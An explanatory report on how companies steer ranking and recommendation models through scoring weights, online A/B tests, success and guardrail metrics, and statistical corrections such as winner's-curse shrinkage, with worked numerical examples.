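# Governing ranking and recommendation models through metrics and online experiments

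## Why ranking teams judge their models by results

A ranking model is a learned model that scores items, such as posts, videos or search results, so that a system can order them for a user. Search engines, social feeds, video sites and online shops depend on these models because each holds far more items than anyone could look through. The companies that run them mostly check a model by changing something, showing the changed version to a random share of users, and comparing what those users do with what other users do. This report uses the term outcome-level control for steering a system by measuring the results of changes to it, without reading how it computes its output.

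### How a ranking model scores items

When a person opens a feed, the system first collects candidates, often a few hundred or a few thousand posts. For each post, the ranking model uses data about the viewer (past likes and replies, accounts followed), the post and the moment to make a set of predictions about what the viewer would do with it. X (2026) lists fifteen of these predictions in the notes to its published ranking code. Most concern welcome actions such as a like, a reply or a click, but four concern unwelcome ones: marking a post as uninteresting, and muting, blocking or reporting. LinkedIn's *From Features to Transformers* (2025) gives a shorter list: like, comment, share, vote, click and "long dwell" (staying on a post beyond a set time).

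A formula then turns the predictions into one number. Each action has a weight w, the model supplies a probability p, and the score is the sum of the products:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Instagram call this formula the value model in *Baseline and Incremental*. Instagram's version also multiplies some groups of terms together. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a collection of evidence from industry, notes that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments.

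X published its weights in August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists them as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link to share it. Suppose the system has to order two posts for one viewer, a holiday photo and a guide to repairing a bicycle. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Post | Like (weight 0.5) | Reply (weight 5) | Copied link (weight 20) | Score |
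|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 | 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Repair guide | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 | 0.006 × 20 = 0.12 | 0.27 |

The guide ranks first, although the viewer is three times as likely to like the photo. If the team doubles the weight on likes to 1, the photo scores 0.37 and the guide 0.32, so the photo ranks first. The team makes this change by editing one number in a settings file, without retraining the model.

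The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will take each action. They don't multiply counts of actions the post has already received, as Hutchinson's description of a copied link as worth 40 likes suggests. X gives a report a weight of −234, which some people misread as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny, and only a very large weight lets it affect the score at all.

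### From written rules to learned functions

Early social feeds showed the newest posts first, a rule anyone could understand. In 2016, Twitter (now X) and Instagram both moved to ranking by predicted engagement, meaning the likelihood that a viewer will act on a post. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* lists Facebook, LinkedIn and Reddit among the other platforms that made the change. In a 2020 experiment, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed. Over the next three months, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, Guess and colleagues reported in 2023. These large drops suggest that a company could lose much of its users' time by going back to a chronological feed, but they don't show which feed served people better.

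Twitter made the move in two stages. When the company published its formula in 2023, learned models already supplied the probabilities, but people still set the weights and had designed many of the models' inputs. Engineers call such inputs hand-engineered features. An example is how often a viewer had liked a given author's posts in the past month. By 2026 X said it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, now takes in the viewer's history of likes, replies and shares largely unprocessed and learns which parts of it matter. Elon Musk, who owns X, dated "purely AI" ranking there to November 2025, according to Social Media Today.

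Not every company has gone as far. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes LinkedIn's existing model, which still took a large number of features, some numeric, some categorical, and some learned codes for posts and people. X also kept more rules than one might expect from its notes. Filters remove posts from blocked accounts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, after the weighted sum, the second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, while a post from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 75%.

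The weights survived both stages and are still the easiest part of the system to read. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, reported from a file in the code that a reply carried 27 times the weight of a retweet in 2023. In August 2026 the ratio was about 5. This doesn't show that X now cares less about replies, since each set of weights multiplies the output of a different model. Still, anyone can see that the ratio changed, while no one can inspect what the model learned in between in a comparable way.

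### What engineers know, and what they do not

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, give a precise statement of the division for YouTube. Engineers choose a configuration, written Φ. It contains the architecture of the network, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network during training) and the reward, which is the rule that turns logged behaviour into the target the model learns to predict. Training then searches for the parameters θ, the numbers inside the network, that give the lowest error L on the logged data D:

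θ*(Φ) = arg min over θ of L(D; θ, Φ)

YouTube ultimately wants something else, long-term user satisfaction, which it tracks through live metrics M. So the engineers have a second problem on top of the first. They look for the configuration whose trained model does best on M, while costs G, such as the cost of training, stay under a limit C:

Φ* = arg max over Φ of M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

A computer can solve the first problem by adjusting the model in small steps that reduce L, because L is a formula. M has no such formula, so it can be measured only after real people have used the trained model for a while, and the measurement is noisy. L can also improve while M gets worse. Wang and colleagues warn that, given a badly chosen reward, a model may lower its error while leaving users less satisfied.

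Engineers, then, know a good deal about their models. They know the training data. LinkedIn, for example, first trains its existing model on three weeks of feed records and then adds each new day's records. They know the objective because they wrote it. They know the architecture, which at YouTube takes on the order of a thousand lines of code, of which a typical human change touches about ten. They also know the weights in the scoring formula. Instagram tunes its weights by Bayesian optimisation, an automated search that tries settings on live traffic and uses the results to pick the next settings. An engineer there can look up any weight, but the only reason for its exact value may be that it did well in tests.

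Ranking teams do not know the function that their model has learned. An engineer could print every parameter and still not see why one viewer's predicted chance of replying is 2% and another's 4%, or what the model would do with a kind of post it has rarely met. Engineers can learn some things without looking inside the network, by comparing its outputs with quantities they understand. Using a week of logs, Chen and colleagues compared Instagram's predictions of likes with the viewer's own past rate of liking and found a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would mean that the two order cases identically). Much of what looked like a prediction about the post reflected the viewer's habits.

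Unreadable models are only part of the reason for this practice. Instagram's value model is an ordinary formula, yet its engineers still test every new term on live users, because the effect of a term depends on the other terms and on how people respond. Outsiders met the same limit when Twitter published its code in 2023, since even a complete understanding of the code would not explain how people respond to it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the formula, but said of one question the code left open, "Only Twitter knows, provided they've A/B tested it."

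### The control loop

A change to a ranking system normally goes through several steps, from an idea to a long comparison after launch. Chen and colleagues document a small change at Instagram that illustrates most of them.

The model predicts how likely a viewer is to share a post outside Instagram, but some people share all the time, so a high prediction may reflect the person more than the post. The engineers proposed an extra term that gives a post more credit when the prediction is high relative to that viewer's past sharing rate. Engineers have usually come up with such ideas, though AI agents now supply some of them at YouTube.

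The next step is offline evaluation, which means scoring a candidate model on logged data or human ratings before any user sees it. It takes few resources, and teams use it to discard weak ideas. For the sharing term, the engineers checked how closely the prediction tracked the viewer's past rate, since a close match would suggest a habit worth separating out. The correlation was only 0.245, ninth of the ten signals they compared. They kept the idea because the recorded rate was zero in 89% of cases, which made the data too sparse for the low correlation to mean much. A more basic problem is that logs record how people responded to the old ranking, so they can give only indirect evidence about a new one.

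The team runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the current version or a changed one and compares the results. The difference that the change causes is its treatment effect. Instagram gave each version 3% of traffic and compared a week of results. Although the offline result was near the bottom of the list, outside shares rose by 21.05% with the new term, and sessions, meaning separate visits to the app, rose by 0.041%.

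The test measured sessions, even though the term was about sharing, because Chen and colleagues treat sessions as the best available proxy for the number of people who use Instagram each day, and as hard to inflate merely by reordering posts. A north star metric is the long-term outcome a company says it wants, such as retained users or satisfaction. A short test cannot measure it, so teams rely on a proxy metric, which stands in for the north star and can be measured within the test. A team's overall evaluation criterion is the metric, or weighted combination of metrics, by which it judges a test a success. Guardrail metrics are those that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, whatever else it improves.

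People then decide whether a tested change goes to all users, in a meeting or procedure called the launch review. Instagram's reviewers looked at the sharing term against a full panel of metrics and guardrails, and approved the bundle of changes that contained it based on a 0.030% rise in sessions. Even a gain that small is considered worthwhile at Instagram's size. Reviewers at Instagram and elsewhere also weigh costs and benefits that no metric in the test captures.

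After a change is approved, the team releases it to a gradually larger share of users, so that a fault shows up while it still affects few people. How easily the team can reverse the change depends on what kind of change it is. Engineers can add a new term to Instagram's formula by changing settings, which takes hours to ship and can be undone as quickly, but a newly trained model takes far more work to build and test.

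Some companies keep a holdout, a random group of users who don't receive one or more launched changes for months or years. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and Bandy and Lazovich reported in 2022 that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others. A holdout requires the company to withhold what it believes is a better product, and most changes never get one. For an ordinary change, the short A/B test is usually the only measurement of its effect on people.

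### Thousands of short tests

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. Booking.com runs over 25,000, Microsoft runs about 100,000, and Meta reports running hundreds of thousands. These totals cover every kind of product change, including ranking, and companies may count experiments differently. A platform that runs 100,000 a year starts about 270 a day. No committee could study that many changes in depth, but a common procedure with common metrics makes the volume manageable.

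Individual tests are short, typically lasting from three days to three months, depending on how often people use the product. A social media company may learn enough in under a week, while a travel site has to wait for people to book trips. Gupta and colleagues found in 2019 that most experiments across 13 organisations ran for two weeks or less.

The specialists at the workshop all agreed that platforms put long-term business results first but cannot run ordinary experiments long enough to observe them. Their standard problem was to predict how many people would still be using a service daily six months after a change to its ranking algorithm, based on seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits. A company that ships thousands of changes a year makes such predictions repeatedly, mostly without checking them later. It also relies on averages over users and metrics chosen by its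 own staff to judge a model whose workings nobody has read.

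## How an online experiment measures a change

A platform that starts hundreds of tests a day analyzes each one with the same short statistical calculation. Statisticians developed the method for farm and medical trials. It doesn't require a theory of how a treatment works, so it suits models whose inner workings nobody can interpret.

### Why random assignment works

Before a test begins, engineers decide what share of users will get the current ranking (the control group) and what share will get the changed one (the treatment group). Software then assigns each user to a group, usually by passing the user's ID and the experiment's name through a function whose output is effectively random. Users stay in the same group on every visit, and their assignment doesn't depend on their age, their habits, how much they like the product, or any other personal trait.

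Teams assign users at random to rule out other explanations for a difference in behaviour. If people could choose the new ranking, the keenest users would try it first, and their heavier use would look like an effect of the ranking. If the team gave it to everyone and compared this week with last week, a holiday or a big news story could account for the difference. With random assignment, both groups contain nearly the same mix of people and experience the same events. Drawing on their experience at Microsoft, Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Dirty Dozen* that the change is then the only consistent difference between the groups. Any difference in behaviour too large for chance must therefore come from the change.

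This reasoning doesn't depend on what happens inside the model. A team can swap one neural network for another with different parameters and still learn whether people come back more often. But it learns only the average effect of the whole change, including any bugs and delays that came with the new network, not which part caused it. The reasoning holds only if the version one user gets doesn't affect users in the other group, which often isn't true on social networks.

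### From two averages to an estimate

The estimated treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' averages. Even if the change did nothing, the averages would differ a little, because each group contains different people. The standard error measures how large such chance differences typically are. If the metric has standard deviation s among users, and each group has n users, then:

standard error = s × √(2/n)

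95% confidence interval = observed difference ± 1.96 × standard error

Suppose the users of a feed make 10 visits a week on average, with a standard deviation of 10, since some come once and others forty times. A team tests a new ranking with 160,000 users in each group and finds averages of 10.00 visits for the old ranking and 10.10 for the new one. Both averages are noisy and their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 10² / 160,000), or about 0.035. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.03 to 0.17 visits a week, or from 0.3% to 1.7%. If the team repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so the team would call the result statistically significant, but the true gain could easily be half the observed one.

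Teams also report a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. Here it is about 0.005, well under the usual threshold of 0.05. When a p-value is 0.05, the chance that the result is a fluke is usually higher than 5%, and depends on how often the team's ideas work. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, found that books on A/B testing and the documentation of companies that sell testing software mistakenly give this chance as 5%.

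How many users does a test need? The team first picks δ, the smallest effect it wants to be able to detect. It will accept a result as significant only if the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. It also wants a good chance of clearing that bar when the true effect is δ. This chance is the test's power, and the custom is 80%. Estimates scatter around the true effect, and 80% of them fall above δ minus 0.84 standard errors, so that point has to sit exactly at the bar:

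δ − 0.84 × standard error = 1.96 × standard error

So δ must be 2.8 standard errors. Substituting s × √(2/n) for the standard error and solving for n gives 15.7 × s²/δ², which practitioners round up:

n = 16 × s²/δ² users per group

If the standard deviation equals the mean, as in the example, detecting a 1% change takes 16/0.01² = 160,000 users per group. Detecting a 0.1% change takes a hundred times as many, or 16/0.001² = 16 million per group.

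Effects are usually small. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, who between them have reviewed thousands of experiments, put typical changes at under 1% in *Power Analysis is Essential* (2026). They cite a study of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which effects rarely exceeded 0.3%. At Airbnb, 250 tests of search ranking over a year and a half raised bookings by 6% in total, and the average successful test added 0.3%. Instagram's sharing term raised sessions by 0.041%. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the rule requires about 95 million users per group to detect that change reliably, and only a handful of companies have that many.

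Teams can somewhat reduce the number of users a test needs. They often use each user's behaviour before the test to subtract differences that already existed. Kessler (2026) notes in the Amazon paper *Rewarding Noise* that such techniques can cut the variance by more than 20%, which cuts the required number of users by the same share. Teams can also choose a metric that responds more strongly to the change being tested. The video platforms ShareChat and Moj went through hundreds of past experiments to find such metrics, according to *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024). However, a more responsive metric may not represent what the company wants.

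### What live tests bring to light

Most ideas that companies test fail to improve the company's chosen criterion. According to figures that Kohavi and colleagues collected, the share that succeeded was about 33% at Microsoft as a whole, 15% at Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% in Airbnb search. These figures are approximate because companies count successes differently. Engineers believed in each of these ideas enough to build it, but without a test nobody could tell which ones helped, which had no effect and which did harm.

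A new ranking may be better in principle but arrive half a second late or crash on older phones. The test measures the version that users get, so the results include the effects of such faults. Microsoft's teams compute hundreds of metrics per test partly for this reason. Page load time is usually a guardrail metric on Bing and on the news site MSN. Dmitriev and colleagues say that perhaps the most common misreading of a test is to attribute to a feature an effect caused by a bug in its code. *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (Schultzberg and Ottens, 2024), written at Spotify, therefore advises teams to check that the new version changes what it was meant to change before asking whether users benefit.

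Ranking teams learn the most from failed experiments on models that had looked better offline. Data Science Central, a trade site, reports that across Booking.com's machine-learned models, the correlation between improvement offline and improvement in conversion (the share of visitors who book) was −0.1, which is effectively no relation. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of the study, concludes that model performance is not the same as business performance. One explanation is that the models were already good enough that further accuracy brought in no more bookings. Another is that a slightly better model makes the same choice as the old one for most users, so few people see a difference.

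*Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) reports that Netflix researchers also found that offline experiments predicted A/B test results less well than they had hoped. It also describes a Google News test in which a new method raised clicks on recommended stories by about 30% among fairly active users. The extra clicks came from other parts of the page, so total clicks on the site did not rise. A log of past clicks on recommendations could hardly have shown this shift.

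One problem is that the logs come from the old ranking. If a new model puts an item first that the old one never showed, the logs can't show how users would have responded to it. Users also click more on items at the top. Engineers can estimate and correct for this effect, but Schultzberg and Ottens consider the missing items the harder problem. The scoring procedure matters too. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) tested models on sparse and dense versions of the same data and concluded that differences between models may come as much from the evaluation method as from the models.

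Offline scores can still be useful. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran a large live experiment at the German retailer OTTO and found that some offline metrics tracked clicks, purchases after a click, and units sold. But such a relation may not last. GitHub compared offline and live results for 20 candidate models for Copilot, its coding assistant. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that one offline measure rose with a live metric in one phase and fell as that metric rose in the other. A team that relied on the relation from the earlier phase would have picked the wrong models in the later one.

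*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) argues that live tests aren't always better than offline evaluation. An A/B test measures each algorithm on different people, so the errors in the two averages are independent and add up. Offline evaluation scores both algorithms on the same data, so some of the errors are shared and cancel out when the two are compared. Offline evaluation can therefore pick the better algorithm more often, even when its estimate of each one is less accurate. This is an advantage when a test is small, but it doesn't help with reactions that the logs never recorded.

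### When the groups don't match

If a team splits its users evenly but ends up with noticeably more in one group, something in the experiment is broken. Engineers call this a sample ratio mismatch. The missing users are rarely random. For instance, if the new version is slow, impatient users may leave before the system records them, making the treatment group look more patient than it was.

A chi-square test detects a mismatch by comparing the actual number of users in each group with the planned number. For an even split, this amounts to dividing the difference between the groups by the square root of the total. With 1,000,000 users in one group and 1,005,000 in the other, the result is 3.5, and chance would produce a result at least this large in about one in 2,400 tests. With this many users, a difference of half a percent is strong evidence of a fault.

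A 2023 study of advertisements with curved or sharp corners was meant to split views evenly, but the curved ads received 65,495 views and the sharp ones 83,331. Kohavi and colleagues put the probability of such a split arising by chance at about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰. Google's advertising system had shown each ad to the people it considered most likely to click, so the groups were not random. Kohavi and colleagues also describe a test of a donation box with rounded corners by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Donations appeared to fall by 15%. Staff found this implausible and asked a statistician, who noticed that a bug had caused the treatment group's share of the data to vary between 50% and 100%. As a result, the two groups had different proportions of visitors from each day.

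The counts can also help locate the fault. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) describes a test in which the mismatch was about 11% in one country and close to zero in most others. Investigators traced this to a filter that removed visitors as suspected bots if they did too much in a short time. In another test, a redirect to a new page sometimes failed or took too long, and the mismatch appeared as soon as the test started. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends comparing the groups' counts at each stage. If the counts match at assignment but not when users reach the changed feature, the feature may be slow or failing.

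Even when the groups match, a metric can average over a different mix of events in each. When MSN tested opening links from its home page in a new tab, the home page's average load time rose 8.32%, although no page had become slower. In the control group, people who had read a story pressed the back button, which reloaded the home page quickly from the browser's memory. People in the treatment group still had the home page open in its old tab, so they made 7.8% fewer loads, and the missing loads were mostly fast. Dmitriev and colleagues advise teams to report the numerator and denominator of every ratio separately, so that such shifts are visible.

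When the groups don't match, standard practice is to discard the result, find the fault and run the experiment again. Large companies automate the check for a mismatch. Ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look at the data. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) developed a test that remains valid under continuous monitoring, so engineers can stop a broken experiment soon after it starts.

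### Stopping early, searching widely and novelty

Checking the main result repeatedly causes a similar problem. Suppose a change has no effect, and the team checks the p-value ten times at even intervals, planning to stop as soon as it falls below 0.05. The chance of declaring an effect is then about 19%, not 5%, because random variation has ten chances to produce a p-value below the threshold. The simplest defence is to fix the length of the test in advance and ignore the p-value until the test ends, except to stop a change that is doing serious harm.

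Another defence is an "always-valid" p-value, which sets a stricter bar so that the overall chance of a false alarm stays below 5% however often people look, though the test usually has to run longer. The result also depends on how the software implements the method. In a test that Kohavi and colleagues ran on the website of SeaWorld, an American theme park, the testing platform Optimizely gave an always-valid p-value of 0.08, while the standard calculation at the planned end gave 0.20, even though the stricter method should have given the larger number. The platform's confidence also went up and down during the test, although Optimizely had said in its documentation that it would only rise. Optimizely's support staff attributed this to a feature that resets the calculation when user behaviour drifts.

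A team can also mistake noise for an effect by checking many metrics or groups, even if it checks each only once. If it tracks 200 metrics and the change affects none of them, about ten will still be significant at the 0.05 level. The same happens when the team breaks the results down by country, age or device until it finds a group that seems to have benefited. Small groups are especially likely to mislead because their estimates are noisier. A group containing a tenth of the users has a standard error about three times that of the whole test.

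Naming the overall evaluation criterion before the test starts protects against most of this, because a surprising rise in another metric then counts as an idea for a new test. If many comparisons matter, statisticians tighten the threshold. The Copilot study used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those it accepts. The procedure sorts the p-values and compares each with a limit that gets stricter as the number of comparisons grows.

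Even with single, properly sized tests, a larger share of wins is false than the 5% significance threshold suggests. If 100 of 1,000 ideas work, tests with 80% power detect 80 of them. Of the 900 ideas that do nothing, 2.5%, or about 22, show a significant gain by chance (another 2.5% show a significant loss). So 22% of the apparent wins are false. If the tests are too small and have only 20% power, they detect 20 good ideas and still produce about 22 false wins, so more than half the wins are false. Kohavi and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.01 or 0.005 for this reason, and a second test for surprising results. In a comment on the paper, Kohavi adds that Airbnb's search team used 0.01 and repeated any test whose p-value fell between 0.01 and 0.10.

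Early results can mislead because users' reactions change over time. Regular users may click on an unfamiliar kind of recommendation out of curiosity and lose interest within days, which analysts call a novelty effect. They may also need time to get used to a change they eventually prefer. Teams usually plot the effect by the number of days since each user first saw the change, and extend the test if the effect is still changing. They can also separately analyze users who joined after the test began and never used the old version. Measuring effects that develop over months requires other methods.

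### The winner's curse

Changes that pass a test tend to do worse afterwards than the test suggested, even if the team avoided every mistake described so far. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It happens because a test result reflects both the change's real effect and luck, and the changes with the best results tend to have benefited from both.

A simple model gives its size. Suppose the true effects of a team's ideas follow a normal distribution, a bell curve, with mean zero and variance τ². A test adds normally distributed noise with variance σ², the square of the standard error. If the true effect is θ, the observed effect is x = θ + noise. The team sees x and wants to know θ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of θ given x is proportional to the density of θ times the density of x given θ:

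exp(−θ²/2τ²) × exp(−(x − θ)²/2σ²)

As a function of θ, this is another bell curve, so its peak is also its mean. At the peak the slope of the exponent is zero:

−θ/τ² + (x − θ)/σ² = 0

Solving for θ gives the expected true effect:

expected θ = x × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

If the noise has the same variance as the true effects, the expected true effect is half the observed effect, so for an observed gain of 0.3% the expected true gain is 0.15%. With four times as many users, the noise variance σ² falls to a quarter, the factor rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the expected true gain for the same observation is 0.24%. If the average effect of the team's ideas isn't zero, the estimate shrinks towards that average instead of zero.

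A 2023 study reported that rounded buttons raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits to a website. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three sites, each with about two million users or more, and found gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant. Even if rounding really raised clicks by 2%, a test as small as the original would have had a 3% chance of detecting it, and a significant result would have overstated the gain by a factor of about 28 on average.

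Large companies run much bigger tests but look for much smaller effects, so the curse affects them too. In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler applied a version of the formula to the features that passed Amazon's tests in 2023. Their combined effect on an engagement metric was nearly 60% smaller than the raw results implied. The correction also changed the ranking of teams. One product group's share of the total fell by about half, while another's rose by around 40%, so the raw results could have led Amazon to invest in the wrong places. However, the corrected figures depend on the assumed bell curve and don't come from retesting the features.

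*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from 167 experiments that Meta repeated with new samples. Measured against the repeat results, the original estimates had an average error of 1.280 thousandths, which fell to 1.121 after shrinking all of them by the same rule. A method that shrinks very large effects less reduced the error to 1.012, 21% below the raw figure. Meta's true effects evidently included more big wins than a bell curve would predict, and the uniform rule shrank those too much.

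Teams can also choose the winner using one part of the data and measure its effect on the rest, so that the luck that helped it win doesn't inflate the estimate. This leaves fewer users for each step. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections in simulations and found that none was best overall. Repeatedly splitting the data worked best when the versions were nearly equal, and the raw estimate worked best when they differed greatly. The raw averages were also a good guide to which version to launch. In a single test with equal groups, then, the winner's curse mainly distorts a company's estimate of its gain.

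Judging tests by shrunken estimates can also affect which ideas teams test. A team that gets credit for raw results benefits from running many small, noisy tests, since each is another chance at a lucky result, and this incentive grows as automation makes tests cheaper. In 2024 the managers of one part of Amazon's site began to judge tests by shrunken estimates. Kessler compared five months before the switch with the same five months a year later. Teams ran about 15% fewer tests and launched less than half as many features, but the typical standard error fell by over 30%, and the ratio of real differences between ideas to noise more than doubled. By Kessler's estimate, testing became about 60% more valuable. The managers changed their launch criteria at the same time, so the scoring rule may not explain all of the shift, but another part of the site that kept the raw scores saw no such shift.

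## Success metrics, guardrail metrics and decision rules

A test gives a team an estimate and an interval for every metric it tracks, but the team still has to decide whether to launch the change. Many companies write a decision rule in advance, listing the results a change needs to launch, so that nobody can pick out whichever metric happened to rise.

### Choosing the overall evaluation criterion

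A team cannot compute "users find what they need" from a log, so it has to pick a metric it can compute. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, write that the overall evaluation criterion must be measurable within the test and sensitive, meaning that it responds to the team's changes strongly enough to stand out from the noise. The team must also have reason to believe that raising it causes progress towards the long-term aim.

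A metric can correlate with the long-term aim without being a good success metric. Kohavi (2016), in *Online Controlled Experiments*, gives the example of error messages. Heavy users see more errors and are also less likely to abandon a product, so errors correlate with retention, but showing users more errors would not improve retention.

A metric that represents the aim well may be too insensitive to use. At Bing, Dmitriev and Wu (2016), in *Measuring Metrics*, compared candidate metrics on a collection of past experiments. The people who had run each experiment and a panel of specialists labelled it good or bad for users, drawing on user studies and feedback as well as the existing metrics. Each candidate then got a score:

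agreement = experiments in which the metric moved significantly in the right direction / all experiments

Sessions per user scored lowest of the common metrics compared. People who come back more often have presumably found the product useful, but a search engine can hardly change how often people need to search, and few people switch engines during a two-week test. According to Kohavi's slides, only 0.02% of experiments, or one in 5,000, improved this metric. Instagram can judge changes by sessions partly because it has so many users to test them on.

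Queries per user moved more often, but a rise usually meant that the results had got worse and people had to rephrase their searches. Clicks on ads also tended to rise when search quality fell. Using either as a success metric would have rewarded teams for damaging the product. Small changes to a metric's definition sometimes improved it a great deal. Bing had measured the time until a user's first click. When Dmitriev and Wu counted only clicks after which the user stayed away for at least 30 seconds, the metric's sensitivity almost doubled and its agreement with the labels tripled.

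Kohavi (2023) reports in *A/B Tests* that Bing's criterion was a weighted combination of four metrics. The results page for a typical experiment also showed about 2,000 other metrics, which engineers used to work out why the criterion had changed. Kohavi recommends keeping the criterion to a few metrics because teams asked to improve ten or fifteen at once tend to give up. He also warns against metrics that cover only part of a page. Such a metric would have made the Google News test look like a success.

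### Putting a price on harm

Kohavi once ran the system that sent Amazon's automated marketing emails, such as a notice that an author had a new book out. The team first judged each campaign by the purchases people made after clicking through. This number could only rise as Amazon sent more email, so customers got far too much of it. The team then limited how often each customer could receive an email, but a mediocre message today could block a better one tomorrow, and scheduling around this proved too complicated. What worked was a new criterion:

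value of a campaign = revenue from clicks − unsubscribes × lifetime value lost per unsubscribe

In an invented example, a campaign brings in $20,000 and 1,500 people unsubscribe. If each unsubscribe costs Amazon $15 in future value, the campaign is worth 20,000 − 22,500 = −$2,500, but at $10 each it is worth $5,000. Whether the campaign is worthwhile can therefore depend on the loss per unsubscribe, which the team has to estimate from other data because a short test can't show what a customer would have spent over the following years. Amazon estimated that more than half of its campaigns had a negative value. It then changed its unsubscribe page so that, by default, people left only the type of campaign that had annoyed them.

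To use this kind of weighted criterion, a company must decide how much of each outcome it cares about it would trade for any other. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) points out that agreeing on a criterion takes long research, that a single criterion may not suit a company with several lines of business, and that staff may struggle to interpret a complicated formula.

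A company can instead set a limit on the harm. Bing could easily have raised its advertising revenue by showing more ads, but that would have driven people away. It fixed the average space ads could take up per query and let teams maximise revenue within that space. Guardrail metrics extend this idea to harms whose size a company can't set in advance and has to measure in the test.

### Guardrails as statistical tests

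For each guardrail, the team chooses a margin Δ, the largest loss it will tolerate. A non-inferiority test then checks whether the data rule out a loss bigger than that. Using a one-sided 95% confidence bound, the change passes if:

estimated effect − 1.645 × standard error > −Δ

The earlier example had 160,000 users per group, an average of 10 visits a week and a standard error of 0.035 visits. Say the team will tolerate a loss of 1%, or 0.1 visits. If visits fall by 0.02 in the test, the lower bound is −0.078 and the change passes. If they fall by 0.05, the bound is −0.108 and the change fails, although a fall of that size isn't statistically significant. A change with no effect on visits would pass about 88% of the time.

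Tight margins require very large tests. For an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, the team needs about 12.4 × s²/Δ² users per group, where s is the standard deviation. If s equals the mean, as in the example, a margin of 1% takes about 124,000 users per group and a margin of 0.1% takes 12.4 million. The calculation also assumes an unbiased estimate, which may not hold when users affect one another. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) examines this case.

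Spotify combines such tests into a standard rule. In an example from Schultzberg and colleagues, a team wants people to play more music without playing fewer podcasts. Minutes of music are the success metric and minutes of podcasts are the guardrail. The company recommends shipping only if all of these conditions hold:

- At least one success metric has improved significantly.
- Every guardrail metric has passed its non-inferiority test.
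- No success or guardrail metric, nor any other metric on a watch list (such as the share of users whose app crashes), has got significantly worse.
- No check on the experiment itself, such as the test for a sample ratio mismatch, has failed.

The result is only a recommendation, because people still make the final decision.

### Error rates across several metrics

Adding guardrails makes it harder for a good change to pass. If each of five independent guardrails has 80% power, a harmless change passes all five with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. With ten guardrails, the probability falls to 11%. In either case, a team that sized its test for 80% power on each metric would reject most of its harmless changes.

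Companies commonly correct for multiple metrics by dividing the significance level α, the accepted rate of false positives, by the number of tests. Schultzberg and colleagues show that guardrails don't need this correction. Suppose α is 5% and a change harms podcast listening by more than the margin. The change can ship only if it passes the podcast test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding guardrails can't make shipping more likely, so each one can use the full 5%. Success metrics do need the correction, because a false improvement in any one of them is enough to meet the success condition. With S success metrics, each uses α/S.

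For guardrails, the error rate to correct is β, the accepted chance of missing a good change (20% when power is 80%), because each guardrail adds a test that a good change could fail. With G guardrails, Spotify splits β into G + 1 parts, one for each guardrail and one for the success metrics. This keeps the overall chance of missing a good change at or below β, however the metrics are correlated.

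The watch list and the checks on the experiment can also block a good change by mistake. Spotify allows them a combined false alarm rate a, divided equally among the tests, and each success and guardrail test must then have a miss rate of at most:

(β − a) / ((1 − a)(G + 1))

With five guardrails, β = 20% and a = 5%, each test can have a false negative rate of at most 2.6%, so it needs about 97.4% power instead of 80%. A guardrail test with the same margin then needs about twice as many users.

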